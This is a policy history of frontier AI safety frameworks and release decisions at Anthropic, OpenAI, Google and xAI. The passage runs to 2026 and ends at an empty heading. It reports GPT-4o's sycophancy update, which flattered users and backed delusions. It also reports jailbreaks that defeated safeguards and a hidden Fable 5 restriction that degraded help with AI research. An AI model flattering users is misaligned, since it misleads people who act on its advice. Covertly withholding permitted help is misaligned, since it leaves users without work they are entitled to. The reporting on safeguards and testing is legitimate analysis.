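The "if" is a capability threshold. A model crosses it when it can significantly help people with a basic technical education, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic would compare what attackers could achieve with full access to the model with what they could have achieved using information available online in 2023. It assumed the attackers had money and up to a year, but no special expertise at the start.

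Anthropic must fully test a new model if its effective compute is at least four times that of the last model fully tested, or if six months of smaller improvements have built up. It tests a version without safety training, because safety training can make a model refuse tasks it is able to do. The testers also give the model tools and extra training, as a determined attacker would. If Anthropic cannot show that the model is comfortably below the threshold, the company must treat the model as having crossed it.

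The "then" is a set of safeguards. Before release, red-teaming must show that realistic attackers are highly unlikely to get dangerous help consistently. Anthropic must also be able to find and fix new jailbreaks quickly, and must protect the model's weights from criminals, terrorists and corporate spies, though not from a government that specifically targets the company. Anthropic expected the security work to occupy 5–10% of its staff. It noted that a model might never pass the red-teaming if the company published its weights, since users could train the safeguards away.

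If the safeguards are missing, Anthropic can try a temporary substitute that gives the same protection, such as blocking certain answers or having a weaker model handle that subject. If that fails, it must withdraw the model. If it cannot secure the weights, it must delete them and pause the training of any model at least as capable until its security is good enough. Anthropic expected to need these last measures rarely.

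A commitment like this has an advantage over a general promise to be careful, because the company has to decide what would count as dangerous before it has a finished product and a launch date. It also lets a company release harmless models quickly. But the same company sets the threshold, runs the test and judges the result. Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and a designated safety officer made the final decision, and outsiders would learn of a doubtful decision mainly from what the company published.

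### Where Anthropic loosened its policy

The first version of Anthropic's policy let the company relax its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a rogue state was developing AI so recklessly that it would probably cause an imminent global catastrophe, and Anthropic's AI could help prevent it. Anthropic also would not excuse a dangerous model on the grounds that competitors had equally dangerous ones. To avoid a "race to the bottom", it would compare its models with search engines and textbooks, but not with other companies' language models.

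A footnote to the second version of the policy allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic reasoned that it would then be adding little to a risk that already existed. If it lowered its safeguards, it would have to admit how serious the overall risk was and press the US government to regulate. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that this made all of the policy's commitments conditional in principle, although many readers thought the promise to pause was binding and Anthropic did not correct them.

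OpenAI had reasoned similarly about the full GPT-2, and a company that pauses alone does not remove a danger that a competitor's product already poses. But competition was the main reason to doubt that any company would keep such a promise, and under this footnote a single careless competitor could release Anthropic from it. Anthropic dropped the pause pledge itself in February 2026.

When Anthropic published the second version, it also listed where it had fallen short of the first. It had finished one round of tests three days late. Some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, and tests in one area had not been designed to provide the promised safety margin. The company judged that none of this had created much danger. The breaches of the deadline and the margin were small, but Anthropic then relaxed both rules. It extended the interval between tests from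 three months to six and dropped the fixed margin, explaining that frequent deadlines had led to rushed work and that nobody could yet calculate a reliable margin. These explanations are reasonable, and few other companies volunteered anything comparable.

### What government testers could do

The UK set up its AI Safety Institute around the time of the Bletchley summit. Opinio Juris' *The UK’s Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025) calls it the first state-backed body dedicated to evaluating the safety of advanced models. The United States soon created an institute with the same name inside its national standards agency. The institutes were not regulators, so they could test an unreleased model only if its developer agreed.

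In April 2024 Politico reported that three of four major developers had yet to give the British institute access to their models before release, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*, published the following month. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Politico that pre-release testing was "a nice idea but very difficult to implement".

Access improved over the summer. Anthropic gave the British institute Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in June, and in August both Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements giving the American institute access to major new models before and after release. The two institutes then jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in October, and OpenAI's o1, released in December. They examined how well the models could help with biology, hacking and software development. They called their findings preliminary because they had limited time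 and resources.

The institutes published their results on Claude four weeks after Anthropic released it, reporting that known jailbreaks defeated the safeguards they tested in most cases. The release did not break Anthropic's policy, which required safeguards to withstand persistent attack only once a model crossed a threshold, and Anthropic had judged that this one had not. The institutes could therefore tell a company about a weakness before launch and the public afterward, but they could not delay the launch. Microsoft, Alphabet and xAI did not agree to give US officials even this early access until 2026, according to *‘Dangerous’ Mythos Is Showcasing London’s AI Skills* (Olson, 2026).

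### One week for GPT-4o

OpenAI launched GPT-4o, which could handle text, images and speech, on 13 May 2024. It was the company's first major new model since adopting the Preparedness Framework. In July The Washington Post reported, citing people who spoke anonymously, that OpenAI had squeezed the framework's tests into a single week to meet the launch date and had invited staff to a launch party before the tests began. One of these people told the newspaper, "We basically failed at the process."

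OpenAI replied that it "didn't cut corners on our safety process", but recognised that the launch had been stressful. A member of the preparedness team, also speaking anonymously, told the Post that a week had been enough to complete the tests. But this person admitted that the schedule had been tight, called it "not the best way to do it" and said the company was rethinking its approach.

Both sides therefore agreed that the testing had taken a week but disagreed about whether that was enough. Other testing took longer. According to the system card, more than 100 outside red-teamers worked on GPT-4o in stages from early March to late June, so some were still testing the model more than a month after its public release. OpenAI published the card on 8 August, almost three months after launch. In it, OpenAI rated GPT-4o medium for persuasion, only just above low, and low in the other three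 areas, so the framework permitted the release.

The result suggests that the rushed tests did not let a catastrophically dangerous model through. The order of events is more troubling. If a company sets the launch date and plans the party before testing is finished, its testers know what result everyone expects, and a bad result in the last few days would be very hard to act on. The framework set a maximum level of risk but no minimum testing time, so OpenAI could comply with it in a week. GPT-4 had gone through about six months of testing and safety work the year before.

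The White House commitments may not have applied to GPT-4o. They covered only models more powerful overall than those already available, and OpenAI advertised GPT-4o as matching its existing GPT-4 Turbo on English text and code while being faster and cheaper.

### Why Jan Leike left

Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in the week of the GPT-4o launch. He and OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, who left at the same time, had led its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. On 17 May, the day Google DeepMind published its framework, Leike explained his decision on X, writing that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products." He said he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about its priorities for some time and thought it should spend much more of its effort on security, monitoring, safety and the social effects of AI.

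Leike also complained that his team had sometimes struggled to get enough computing power for its research. In July 2023 OpenAI had promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, to be used over four years. OpenAI disbanded the team after its two leaders left. Altman agreed that the company had "a lot more to do" and said it was committed to doing it.

Leike did not mention GPT-4o's tests, so his resignation does not confirm the Post's account. He was mostly worried about preparation for much more powerful models. By the end of the month he had joined Anthropic, a competitor, but he had run one of OpenAI's main safety programmes and knew how the company divided its resources. His complaint also pointed to a gap in all the new frameworks, since a company could test every model on schedule and still neglect the research it would need when a model failed.

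### What OpenAI held back

In the same year, OpenAI withheld two other products from most of the public for a long time. One, Voice Engine, could imitate a person's voice from a 15-second recording. OpenAI had developed it in late 2022 and was already using it for ChatGPT's preset voices. In March 2024 it announced that a small group of partners was testing voice copying, and that it would not release this feature widely for the time being. The partners had to get the consent of anyone they imitated and tell listeners that the voice was artificial. OpenAI cited the risk of impersonation in an election year and urged banks to stop using voices to identify customers.

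OpenAI held Voice Engine back even though other companies, such as ElevenLabs, were already selling voice cloning, and a year later it still had not released the tool widely. This is good evidence of caution, although Voice Engine was a minor product for OpenAI, and a scandal over a politician's faked voice could have damaged ChatGPT.

OpenAI showed Sora, which makes videos from written descriptions, in February 2024 but gave access only to red-teamers and to selected artists and filmmakers. In October, Kevin Weil, OpenAI's head of product, said the company still needed to improve the model, prevent impersonation and find enough computing power to run it. Paying ChatGPT subscribers in many countries got access in December. Only one of Weil's three reasons was about safety, so OpenAI might have waited just as long without that concern.

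OpenAI even split the release of GPT-4o this way. It released the text version immediately but delayed the new voice mode from June to late July, partly to improve how the model refused certain requests, and then offered it first to a small group of subscribers.

### Test first, then release

By the end of 2024, leading developers were expected to test a major model before releasing it. When the Post accused OpenAI of rushing, the company insisted that it had tested GPT-4o properly. It did not argue that the model was too ordinary to need the tests, as its staff had more or less thought about ChatGPT in 2022. The expectation was firm enough that employees complained to the press when they thought OpenAI had met it only in form.

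Companies were not similarly expected to wait once the tests were done. OpenAI published a long explanation for withholding Voice Engine, but it launched GPT-4o within days of testing it and had to defend only the quality of the tests. The norm for chatbots was now to test and then release quickly. Companies still waited when a specific abuse of a product was easy to imagine, such as copying a voice, and they had promised to wait if a model became capable of helping to cause a catastrophe. None of the three companies reported in 2023 or 2024 that a model had reached that point, so nobody yet knew whether they would keep the promise.

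## Shorter tests and missing reports, 2025

On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of R1, a model that reasons step by step before it answers. Donald Trump returned to the White House the same day and revoked the main US order on AI safety. Although the leading developers did not withdraw their promises to test models and report the results, several launched models that spring before the reports were ready. People who tested OpenAI's models complained that they no longer had enough time.

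### DeepSeek and the change in Washington

R1 roughly matched OpenAI's o1 in mathematics and science at a small fraction of the price. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) reports that DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million output tokens (words or parts of words), while OpenAI charged $60 for o1-preview. DeepSeek put the cost of training the underlying model at about $5.6 million, not counting earlier research. Some analysts doubted the figure, but investors worried that AI companies would need fewer chips, and Nvidia's shares fell 17% between 24 and 27 January.

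On 27 January Sam Altman praised R1 on X and wrote that OpenAI would "pull up some releases". Within a week the company launched o3-mini, a small reasoning model, and deep research, a tool that searches the web and writes long reports. OpenAI had announced o3-mini in December, so R1 could at most have affected its timing. OpenAI published the system card for deep research weeks after it released the tool.

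R1 also pushed OpenAI towards openness. Altman told Reddit users that the company had been "on the wrong side of history" about open models, and in March OpenAI announced that it would release one. Taboga counts that model, gpt-oss, among the American responses to Chinese competition. R1 also weakened the safety argument for waiting, since anyone could now download a model close to o1.

The revoked order, which President Biden signed in October 2023, had required developers of the largest models to tell the government about their training and share red-team test results. It never let officials block a release, and the companies' voluntary promises of July 2023 did not depend on it. Revoking it ended the reporting requirement and showed companies that the new administration had other priorities.

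Vice President JD Vance made those priorities explicit in February at the AI Action Summit in Paris, where he put "pro-growth AI policies" ahead of safety and called AI "an opportunity that the Trump administration will not squander" (Nolan and Kahn, 2025, *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*). The United States and Britain refused to sign the summit's declaration, which called for an open, inclusive and ethical approach to AI. Britain had hosted the first AI Safety Summit only 15 months earlier. Days before the Paris meeting, OpenAI said it "remains committed" to what it had promised at Bletchley and Seoul, but the governments that had asked for those promises were now less likely to complain if it broke them.

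### Days instead of months

In April the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests from months to days. Its eight sources were OpenAI employees and outside testers, according to Jikguard's *OpenAI used to test its AI models for months* (2025). One tester of the forthcoming o3 model called the cut reckless and said, "This is when we should be more cautious, not less", as quoted in City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*. The sources blamed competition from companies such as Meta, Google and xAI.

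The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* also describes two complaints from the sources about the tests themselves. OpenAI had promised to retrain models on specialised material, such as biology, to find out how dangerous a determined attacker could make them, but it had done this only with older, weaker models. It also tested unfinished versions, called "checkpoints", and then released slightly different models. OpenAI replied that its checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models and that no rule required the retraining. Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems, said automated tests had let the company balance speed and thoroughness well.

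The usual comparison with GPT-4 overstates the change, because GPT-4's six months covered safety research and repairs as well as tests. But the testers who reported having less time were comparing their own deadlines, and OpenAI did not say they had as much time as before. It defended itself by saying it could now do the work faster.

OpenAI made that defence part of its rules on 15 April, in the second version of its safety framework. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says that OpenAI could now improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, so its tests had to keep up. Every covered model goes through automated tests, and experts then look more closely if the company's Safety Advisory Group wants more evidence. Automated tests can run in hours, but they find only the dangers that someone has thought to test for.

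Despite the short tests, OpenAI published a system card when it released o3 the next day. The *o3 and o4-mini system card* records the advisory group's judgement that the model was below the new framework's danger threshold in every area.

### Three launches without a report

Other models came out that year with no safety report at launch.

| Model | Launch in 2025 | Safety report | Company's explanation |
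|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March | Six pages on 16 April, a longer report in late June | The first release was "experimental", and Google had tested the model beforehand |
| OpenAI's GPT-4.1 | 14 April | No system card | It was "not a frontier model" |
| xAI's Grok 4 | 9 July | Card dated 20 August | None to Fortune; an adviser said xAI had tested for dangerous capabilities |

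*Gemini 2.5* (Kavukcuoglu, 2025) introduced Gemini 2.5 Pro as Google's most intelligent model and reported that it had debuted at the top of LMArena, a public ranking based on users' votes. It was therefore the kind of model for which Google had promised a report, at the White House in 2023 and again in Seoul. *Gemini AI Release vs. Safety Reports*, from All Global News, pointed out that Google's own researchers had championed model cards in a 2019 paper. Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy, wrote that it knew of no more significant model released without any safety information.

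Google called the charge that it had broken its promises "inaccurate". Kevin Bankston, an adviser at the Center for Democracy and Technology, suggested that the card that eventually appeared was thin either because Google had not finished its safety tests or because it had decided to hold back the results until everyone could use the model. Kahn and Nolan (2025), in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*, reported that Google was by then offering the "preview" widely to American college students. In the card, *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), Google promised a detailed report only once per model family, after general release.

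In August, 60 British lawmakers accused Google of "a troubling breach of trust". Google answered that outside testers, including the UK's AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute), had checked Gemini 2.5 (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*). In April, the company had not answered questions about government testing. If its later statement is right, Google did test the model, and its main failure was not telling the public what it had found. The lawmakers asked Google to count a model as deployed from the day the public could use it. That would close the loophole Google had relied on, because a company can call a release experimental for as long as it likes.

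OpenAI had a better excuse for releasing GPT-4.1 without a report. The White House promises probably did not cover the model, because stronger ones were already available. OpenAI's own reasoning models beat GPT-4.1 on many tests, and it published a card for the strongest of them two days after GPT-4.1 came out. But OpenAI advertised GPT-4.1 as better than GPT-4o, which it had rated a medium risk for persuasion. Kahn and Nolan observed that without a report, nobody outside OpenAI could tell whether the newer model had crossed a threshold.

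xAI, Elon Musk's company, had signed the Seoul commitments but not those made at the White House. Dan Hendrycks, who advised it on safety, denied that it had skipped testing but gave no results, according to Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*. Samuel Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, called the launch "reckless" and a break from the industry's best practices. An OpenAI researcher, Boaz Barak, made a similar complaint and named even DeepSeek among the companies that customarily published such cards, Futurism reported. Both men worked for competitors, but they could shame xAI in this way only because other developers treated a card as normal.

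xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) contains results that would have mattered when the model launched in July. With its safeguards off, one version of Grok 4 answered 71% of questions correctly on a test of virology laboratory problems, where human experts scored 22%. xAI had added filters against biological and chemical weapons and judged the overall risk to be low. But it tested the versions on sale in August, so the card does not establish how well protected Grok 4 was at launch. Microsoft's *Grok 4*, a page in its model catalogue, reports that the company's own tests found Grok 4 more likely to produce harmful content than other models Microsoft offered directly. In September, xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) stated that the company had evaluated that model before release.

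### If a rival is less careful

OpenAI also wrote in its new framework that it "may adjust" its requirements if a competitor released a dangerous model without similar protections.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two levels of danger. A model with "High" capability in biology could give meaningful help to a novice trying to make a known biological threat. A "Critical" model could help an expert create a highly dangerous new threat or, if connected to the right equipment, make a biological threat from start to finish without human intervention. OpenAI promised not to release a High model until safeguards had "sufficiently" reduced the risk of severe harm. It defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

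OpenAI could lower those safeguards only after rigorously confirming that another developer had created or released such a model without comparable ones. It would also have to

- judge that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
- admit publicly that it was making the change
- keep its own safeguards stricter than the other developer's, and publish information to prove it.

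Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, wrote that OpenAI would consider releasing even a critical-risk model if a rival had released a similar one. The framework's exception covers Critical models, but a rival's release would not be enough by itself. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, thought the exception showed that competitive pressure governed the company's decisions. Anthropic had given itself a similar exception in October 2024, without promising to stay stricter than the rival.

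OpenAI's conditions would slow a race to the bottom but not stop it. If every company promised only to be somewhat safer than the least safe one, the least safe one would still set the standard for all of them. OpenAI would also decide for itself whether it had met the conditions. A rival's release could also influence OpenAI without the clause, because the Safety Advisory Group already considers the risk from other companies' models when it decides whether safeguards are sufficient, and OpenAI does not have to announce that.

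The framework also dropped persuasion from the dangers OpenAI would test for before release. The company said persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm, and that it would rely on rules against political manipulation and monitoring for misuse. One outside safety researcher told Goldman and Kahn that this was reasonable, because persuasion is hard to test before release. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, welcomed the update but objected that the framework no longer required tests of retrained models. It now gave such tests as an example of what to run when OpenAI planned to publish a model's weights.

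### The update that flattered its users

Ten days later, on 25 April, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT praise almost any idea. Users reported that it even supported delusions and destructive plans, according to VentureBeat (2025). OpenAI admitted that the update also fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

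OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually frank account of the cause. In the last stage of training, a program scores the model's answers, and training makes high-scoring ones more likely. The score combines several signals, such as correctness and safety. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People often prefer answers that agree with them. The new signal, together with other changes that had each looked useful, weakened the main signal, which had kept flattery in check.

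The update did well on OpenAI's automated tests, but none of them measured sycophancy, the tendency to please the user at the expense of honesty. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly checked whether a malicious person could misuse the model. A small number of users then tried the update and liked it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the test results and the user trial, and released the update.

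OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April, and by Sunday it could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

This was close to an ideal case for iterative deployment because the fault was obvious, users complained loudly, and OpenAI could replace the model on its own servers. Public use exposed within days what the tests had missed. But OpenAI's own testers had already warned it, and it set the warning aside because of evidence from users. A trial that measures whether people like a chatbot will not catch one that flatters them, and OpenAI had used the same kind of approval to train the model. Milder flattery might have gone unnoticed for much longer. The rollback also did not help anyone who had acted on bad advice that weekend.

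OpenAI promised to treat faults in a model's behaviour, including deception and unreliability, as reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence was testers' impressions. It began adding tests for sycophancy to its reviews and planned to let volunteers try some updates early. It also said it would announce even small updates and list their known limitations. It had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since May 2024, but it described safety testing in system cards only for big launches. Under that practice, a company could publish a card for every major model and still update a model used by millions without publishing a card for the update.

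### The first dangerous-capability safeguards

On 22 May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), the level its policy required for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make weapons of mass destruction. This made Anthropic the first leading developer to act as though a model had reached the threshold for stronger protections in its own safety framework.

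Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 could do this, but it could no longer rule it out. In one trial, people who planned how to acquire a biological weapon did about two and a half times as well with the model as with the internet alone. Anthropic added programs that scanned conversations as they happened and blocked dangerous help with weapons. It also tightened security around the model's weights, for example by limiting how fast data could leave the servers that held them. It released the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 the same day under the old rules.

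Shortly before the launch, Anthropic had narrowed its security standard so that it no longer had to protect the weights against sophisticated insiders, such as employees with special access. It argued that it could still meet the standard's purpose. But changing the requirement days before having to meet it invites the suspicion that Anthropic could not have met the original.

OpenAI followed on 17 July with ChatGPT agent, which can use a web browser and carry out tasks for its user. The company treated the model as having High capability in biology, although it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe harm. One program looked for conversations about biology, and a second, slower one checked whether the answers were dangerous. OpenAI could also ban users who kept trying to get dangerous answers.

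Anthropic and OpenAI both did what they had promised while still unsure of the danger. Neither publicly postponed its model, because the safeguards were ready by launch day. The companies had shown that they would put resources into safeguards, but they had not yet faced the harder choice of holding back a finished product because its safeguards did not work.

In July 2025, Altman postponed OpenAI's open-weight model, gpt-oss, for a second time to run more safety tests, since "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back." OpenAI released it on 5 August, about three weeks after the date he had abandoned. To test the model before release, OpenAI's researchers trained a copy to stop refusing dangerous requests, then trained it further on biology problems, with access to a web browser, and on hacking exercises. Even this version did not reach OpenAI's High capability level in either field,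 and it did worse overall than OpenAI's o3.

This delay is better evidence of caution than most delays, because DeepSeek had put OpenAI under pressure to publish an open model and Altman had already announced a date. OpenAI also ran the retraining tests that the Financial Times' sources said it had neglected for its hosted models. Outsiders still cannot tell how much of the three weeks went into safety work. Moonshot released a strong open-weight model, Kimi K2, on the day Altman announced the delay, which gave OpenAI a commercial reason to keep improving its own.

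### New duties in Europe and California

In August 2025 the European Union's AI Act began to apply to general-purpose models. Developers of the most powerful models must test them, reduce serious risks, protect the weights and report serious incidents. The Act leaves the details to a code of practice, which the European Commission published in July. Signing is voluntary, but a company that does not sign must show in another way that it complies with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

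The safety chapter turns much of what companies had promised in Seoul into specific tasks. A developer must write a safety framework, bring in outside testers in most cases, and send a report on each new model to the EU's AI Office by the time of launch. It can send the full report slightly later if it files an interim one first. It must also assess the risk of harmful manipulation, which OpenAI agreed to only months after dropping persuasion from its own framework. OpenAI now keeps a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, for models covered by the Act, alongside the older one.

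The code gives the public less information than it gives regulators. The full report goes to the AI Office, and a company has to publish a summary only where that is needed to deal with the risks. A company could therefore stay as silent as Google was about Gemini 2.5 Pro without necessarily breaking the code, as long as it had reported to the AI Office. Under the Act, the Commission had to wait a year before it could enforce these duties. After that, it could fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide revenue and, if necessary, order it to restrict or withdraw a model.

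California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, relies more on public disclosure. From January 2026, developers must publish a report on each new frontier model by the day they release it. The law defines a frontier model by the computing power used to train it, so a company can no longer decide for itself that a large model isn't one. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework and summarise their tests for catastrophic risks. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days.

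Publishing a model card six weeks late, as xAI did for Grok 4, would violate SB 53 if the model was large enough. Google's excuse would be harder to use, but it could still work because the law exempts access given mainly so that others can develop or evaluate a model. xAI (2025) stated in its updated December framework that it complied with SB 53.

Neither law requires a developer to test for a minimum time. Companies still write their own frameworks and decide how much risk to accept, though in Europe the AI Office can challenge their reasoning. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for breaking its own framework, which makes a voluntary promise enforceable but also gives the company a reason to promise less. The company can change the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. It can also write exceptions into the framework, as OpenAI did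 in April, and then lower its safeguards without breaking it.

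## Anthropic's dropped pledge and the restricted release of Mythos, early 2026

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its safety policy, which many other companies had used as a template for their own, and dropped its promise to pause if it could not make its models safe enough. Six weeks later it announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with exceptional hacking skills, but gave it only to organisations that would use it to repair software.

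### What Anthropic stopped promising

Before version 3.0, Anthropic called its Responsible Scaling Policy a public commitment not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic hopes to follow the industry recommendations too, but "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

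The two lists differ widely on biological weapons. If a model could help a team of experts make a weapon far more destructive than COVID-19, Anthropic recommends that the developer make a strong argument that neither use of the model nor theft of its weights would make such an attack significantly more likely. That would probably require security good enough to keep out government hackers. Anthropic itself promises only to extend the protections it introduced with Claude Opus 4 to more kinds of use, study the most likely routes to such a weapon, and share what it learns with policymakers.

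Anthropic added two kinds of public document to make up for the lost pledge. The first, a Frontier Safety Roadmap, sets goals that Anthropic says are not hard commitments, and the company grades its own progress toward them. One goal is to log all critical AI development work and use AI to search the logs for misconduct by staff or models. The second, a Risk Report, is due every three to six months and must estimate the overall danger from Anthropic's models and explain why the benefits justify it. The reports also cover models used only inside the company if they pose significantly greater risks than the public ones. Anthropic must use an outside reviewer only when a model could achieve two years of AI progress in one and the public version of the report leaves out important information.

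Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model in two situations. It will wait if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have an equivalent, for as long as it keeps a significant lead. It will also wait if every competitor with such a model has strong protections and Anthropic has yet to match them. These promises don't cover the case that most worries people who fear a race, in which several companies have similarly capable models and at least one is careless.

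### Anthropic's reasons and the case against them

Anthropic argued that a company pausing alone could make the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace. This situation had not yet arisen, but Anthropic thought it likely enough to prepare for, so it dropped the pledge before any particular model had tested it.

The thresholds had also proved hard to use. Anthropic explained that its models pass most of the quick biology tests, so it can no longer show that they are harmless, but passing does not show that they are dangerous either. It supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and stronger models are already available by the time such studies end. Anthropic added safeguards as a precaution, but it could not persuade governments and competitors to act on such uncertain evidence.

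Politics had also moved the other way, towards competitiveness and growth. And some protections planned for the higher levels might be impossible for any single company to achieve. Anthropic cited a RAND report that describes security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible". It could have defined the higher levels to be easy to meet, but it thought this would defeat the policy's purpose.

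Williams and Freund, writing for the research organisation GovAI, disliked the change at first but later came to support it. They saw three options for Anthropic. It could keep the pledge and pause, which would mean falling behind. It could keep the pledge and use its escape clause, which would tempt it to argue that each new model added little risk. Their preferred option was for Anthropic to drop the pledge openly and publish more about its decisions. The old policy had also given Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since the admission could trigger expensive measures or a pause.

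They still had serious objections. Releasing a model in breach of the pledge would have caused a scandal, whereas a Risk Report that admits unacceptable danger probably will not. A real pause would also have been a believable warning to governments. Eleven other companies had adopted similar frameworks, and some might now weaken theirs without publishing anything in return. Anthropic also sets its own goals and mostly judges its own progress. Williams and Freund thought it could at least have promised a minimum number of safety staff, or board approval before releasing models above a certain capability.

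They prefer honesty to an unreliable promise partly because they believe Anthropic was unlikely to pause anyway. Someone who thought the old pledge had a reasonable chance of holding would consider its loss more serious. But the change removed no existing safeguard and affects only what Anthropic will do about more dangerous models in future.

### Mythos Preview goes to about 50 partners

Version 3.0 set no threshold for hacking. Earlier versions had listed cyber operations only as a capability under assessment, and Anthropic removed that listing. The thresholds therefore did not require Anthropic to withhold Mythos Preview, which it announced on 7 April.

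Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names 11 outside launch partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software also got access to Mythos Preview. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. It said it did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available, but hoped to offer models of the same class once it had safeguards to block their most dangerous output. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic was concerned the model would make large AI-driven cyberattacks more likely that year.

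Within a few weeks, Anthropic had used Mythos Preview to find thousands of flaws previously unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, was 27 years old and let an attacker crash any machine running the system just by connecting to it. Another, in the video software FFmpeg, was 16 years old, and automated tools had run the faulty line of code five million times without detecting the flaw. The model also combined several flaws in Linux to take complete control of a machine from an ordinary user's account. Anthropic reported the flaws in these three programs to their maintainers, who had fixed them by the time of the announcement.

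*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mozilla used Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 flaws in its Firefox browser, roughly ten times as many as it had found with Claude Opus 4.6. The paper also cites the UK's AI Security Institute, which found that Mythos Preview was the first model to carry out a simulated network break-in from start to finish.

In an update of 22 May, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic reported that it and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. It said the slow part was now checking, reporting and patching what AI had found. A flaw remains dangerous until developers patch it and users install the patch, so early access most helped organisations with enough programmers to act on the results, such as Mozilla.

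Google took part in Glasswing although it competes with Anthropic. OpenAI was not a named launch partner, and its GPT-5.5 was publicly available by June. Anthropic considered Mythos better at hacking, so GPT-5.5 is not a clear case of a competitor releasing what Anthropic had withheld.

### Nine weeks to a public version

On 2 June Anthropic announced that about 150 more organisations would join Project Glasswing, from more than 15 countries and industries such as power, water and healthcare. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) also predicted that many other companies would have models of this class within six to 12 months and might release them without safeguards. Anthropic said it would need very robust safeguards before a general release, and that it and, as far as it knew, all other developers "have yet to develop" them.

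One week later, on 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to everyone and said its safeguards were robust enough. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) remarked on how quickly the company had begun selling a public version after judging that no existing safeguards were sufficient. Anthropic technically kept to its April statement, because Fable 5 uses a newer model than Mythos Preview, but the newer model is about as capable or somewhat more so.

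Fable 5 has separate AI programs, called classifiers, that check for dangerous requests. When they flag one about hacking, biology or chemistry, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user is told. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Participants in an outside bug bounty found no universal jailbreak, meaning a trick that unlocks a range of forbidden tasks, in more than 1,000 hours of attempts. The UK institute made progress towards one in a brief initial test.

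Anthropic's two June statements are easier to reconcile given how crude the safeguards were. On 2 June it had said the challenge was to make safeguards both strong and precise. Fable 5's were strong but imprecise, and blocked most questions about biology and chemistry, including harmless ones. Anthropic said it had accepted this to release the model sooner. It had also doubled the number of people working on the safeguards in the month before launch. Even so, it relied on safeguards for a worldwide release only a week after saying that nobody had adequate ones.

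Another restriction, hidden from users, made Fable 5 give worse help with some AI research. The policy analyst Dean W. Ball called this "shockingly hostile", according to *Behold Mythos!*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Anthropic kept the restriction but agreed to notify users when it applied.

Anthropic released Mythos 5 to its security partners on the same day. It describes Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as two configurations of one model, with some of the blocks removed in Mythos 5. This separates when people get a model from what they can use it for more sharply than OpenAI's release of GPT-2 did, when the public had to wait for a larger version. In June 2026 the public got the same model as the partners but could not use all of its abilities.

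| 2026 | Change in access |
|---|---|
| 7 April | About 50 organisations may use Mythos Preview |
| 2 June | Anthropic announces about 150 more |
| 9 June | Anyone may use Fable 5, and existing partners may use Mythos 5 |
| 12 June | Anthropic suspends Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone |
| 26 June | The US government approves Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |
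| 6 October | Security professionals may apply for one of three levels of access to Anthropic's strongest models |

### The government steps in

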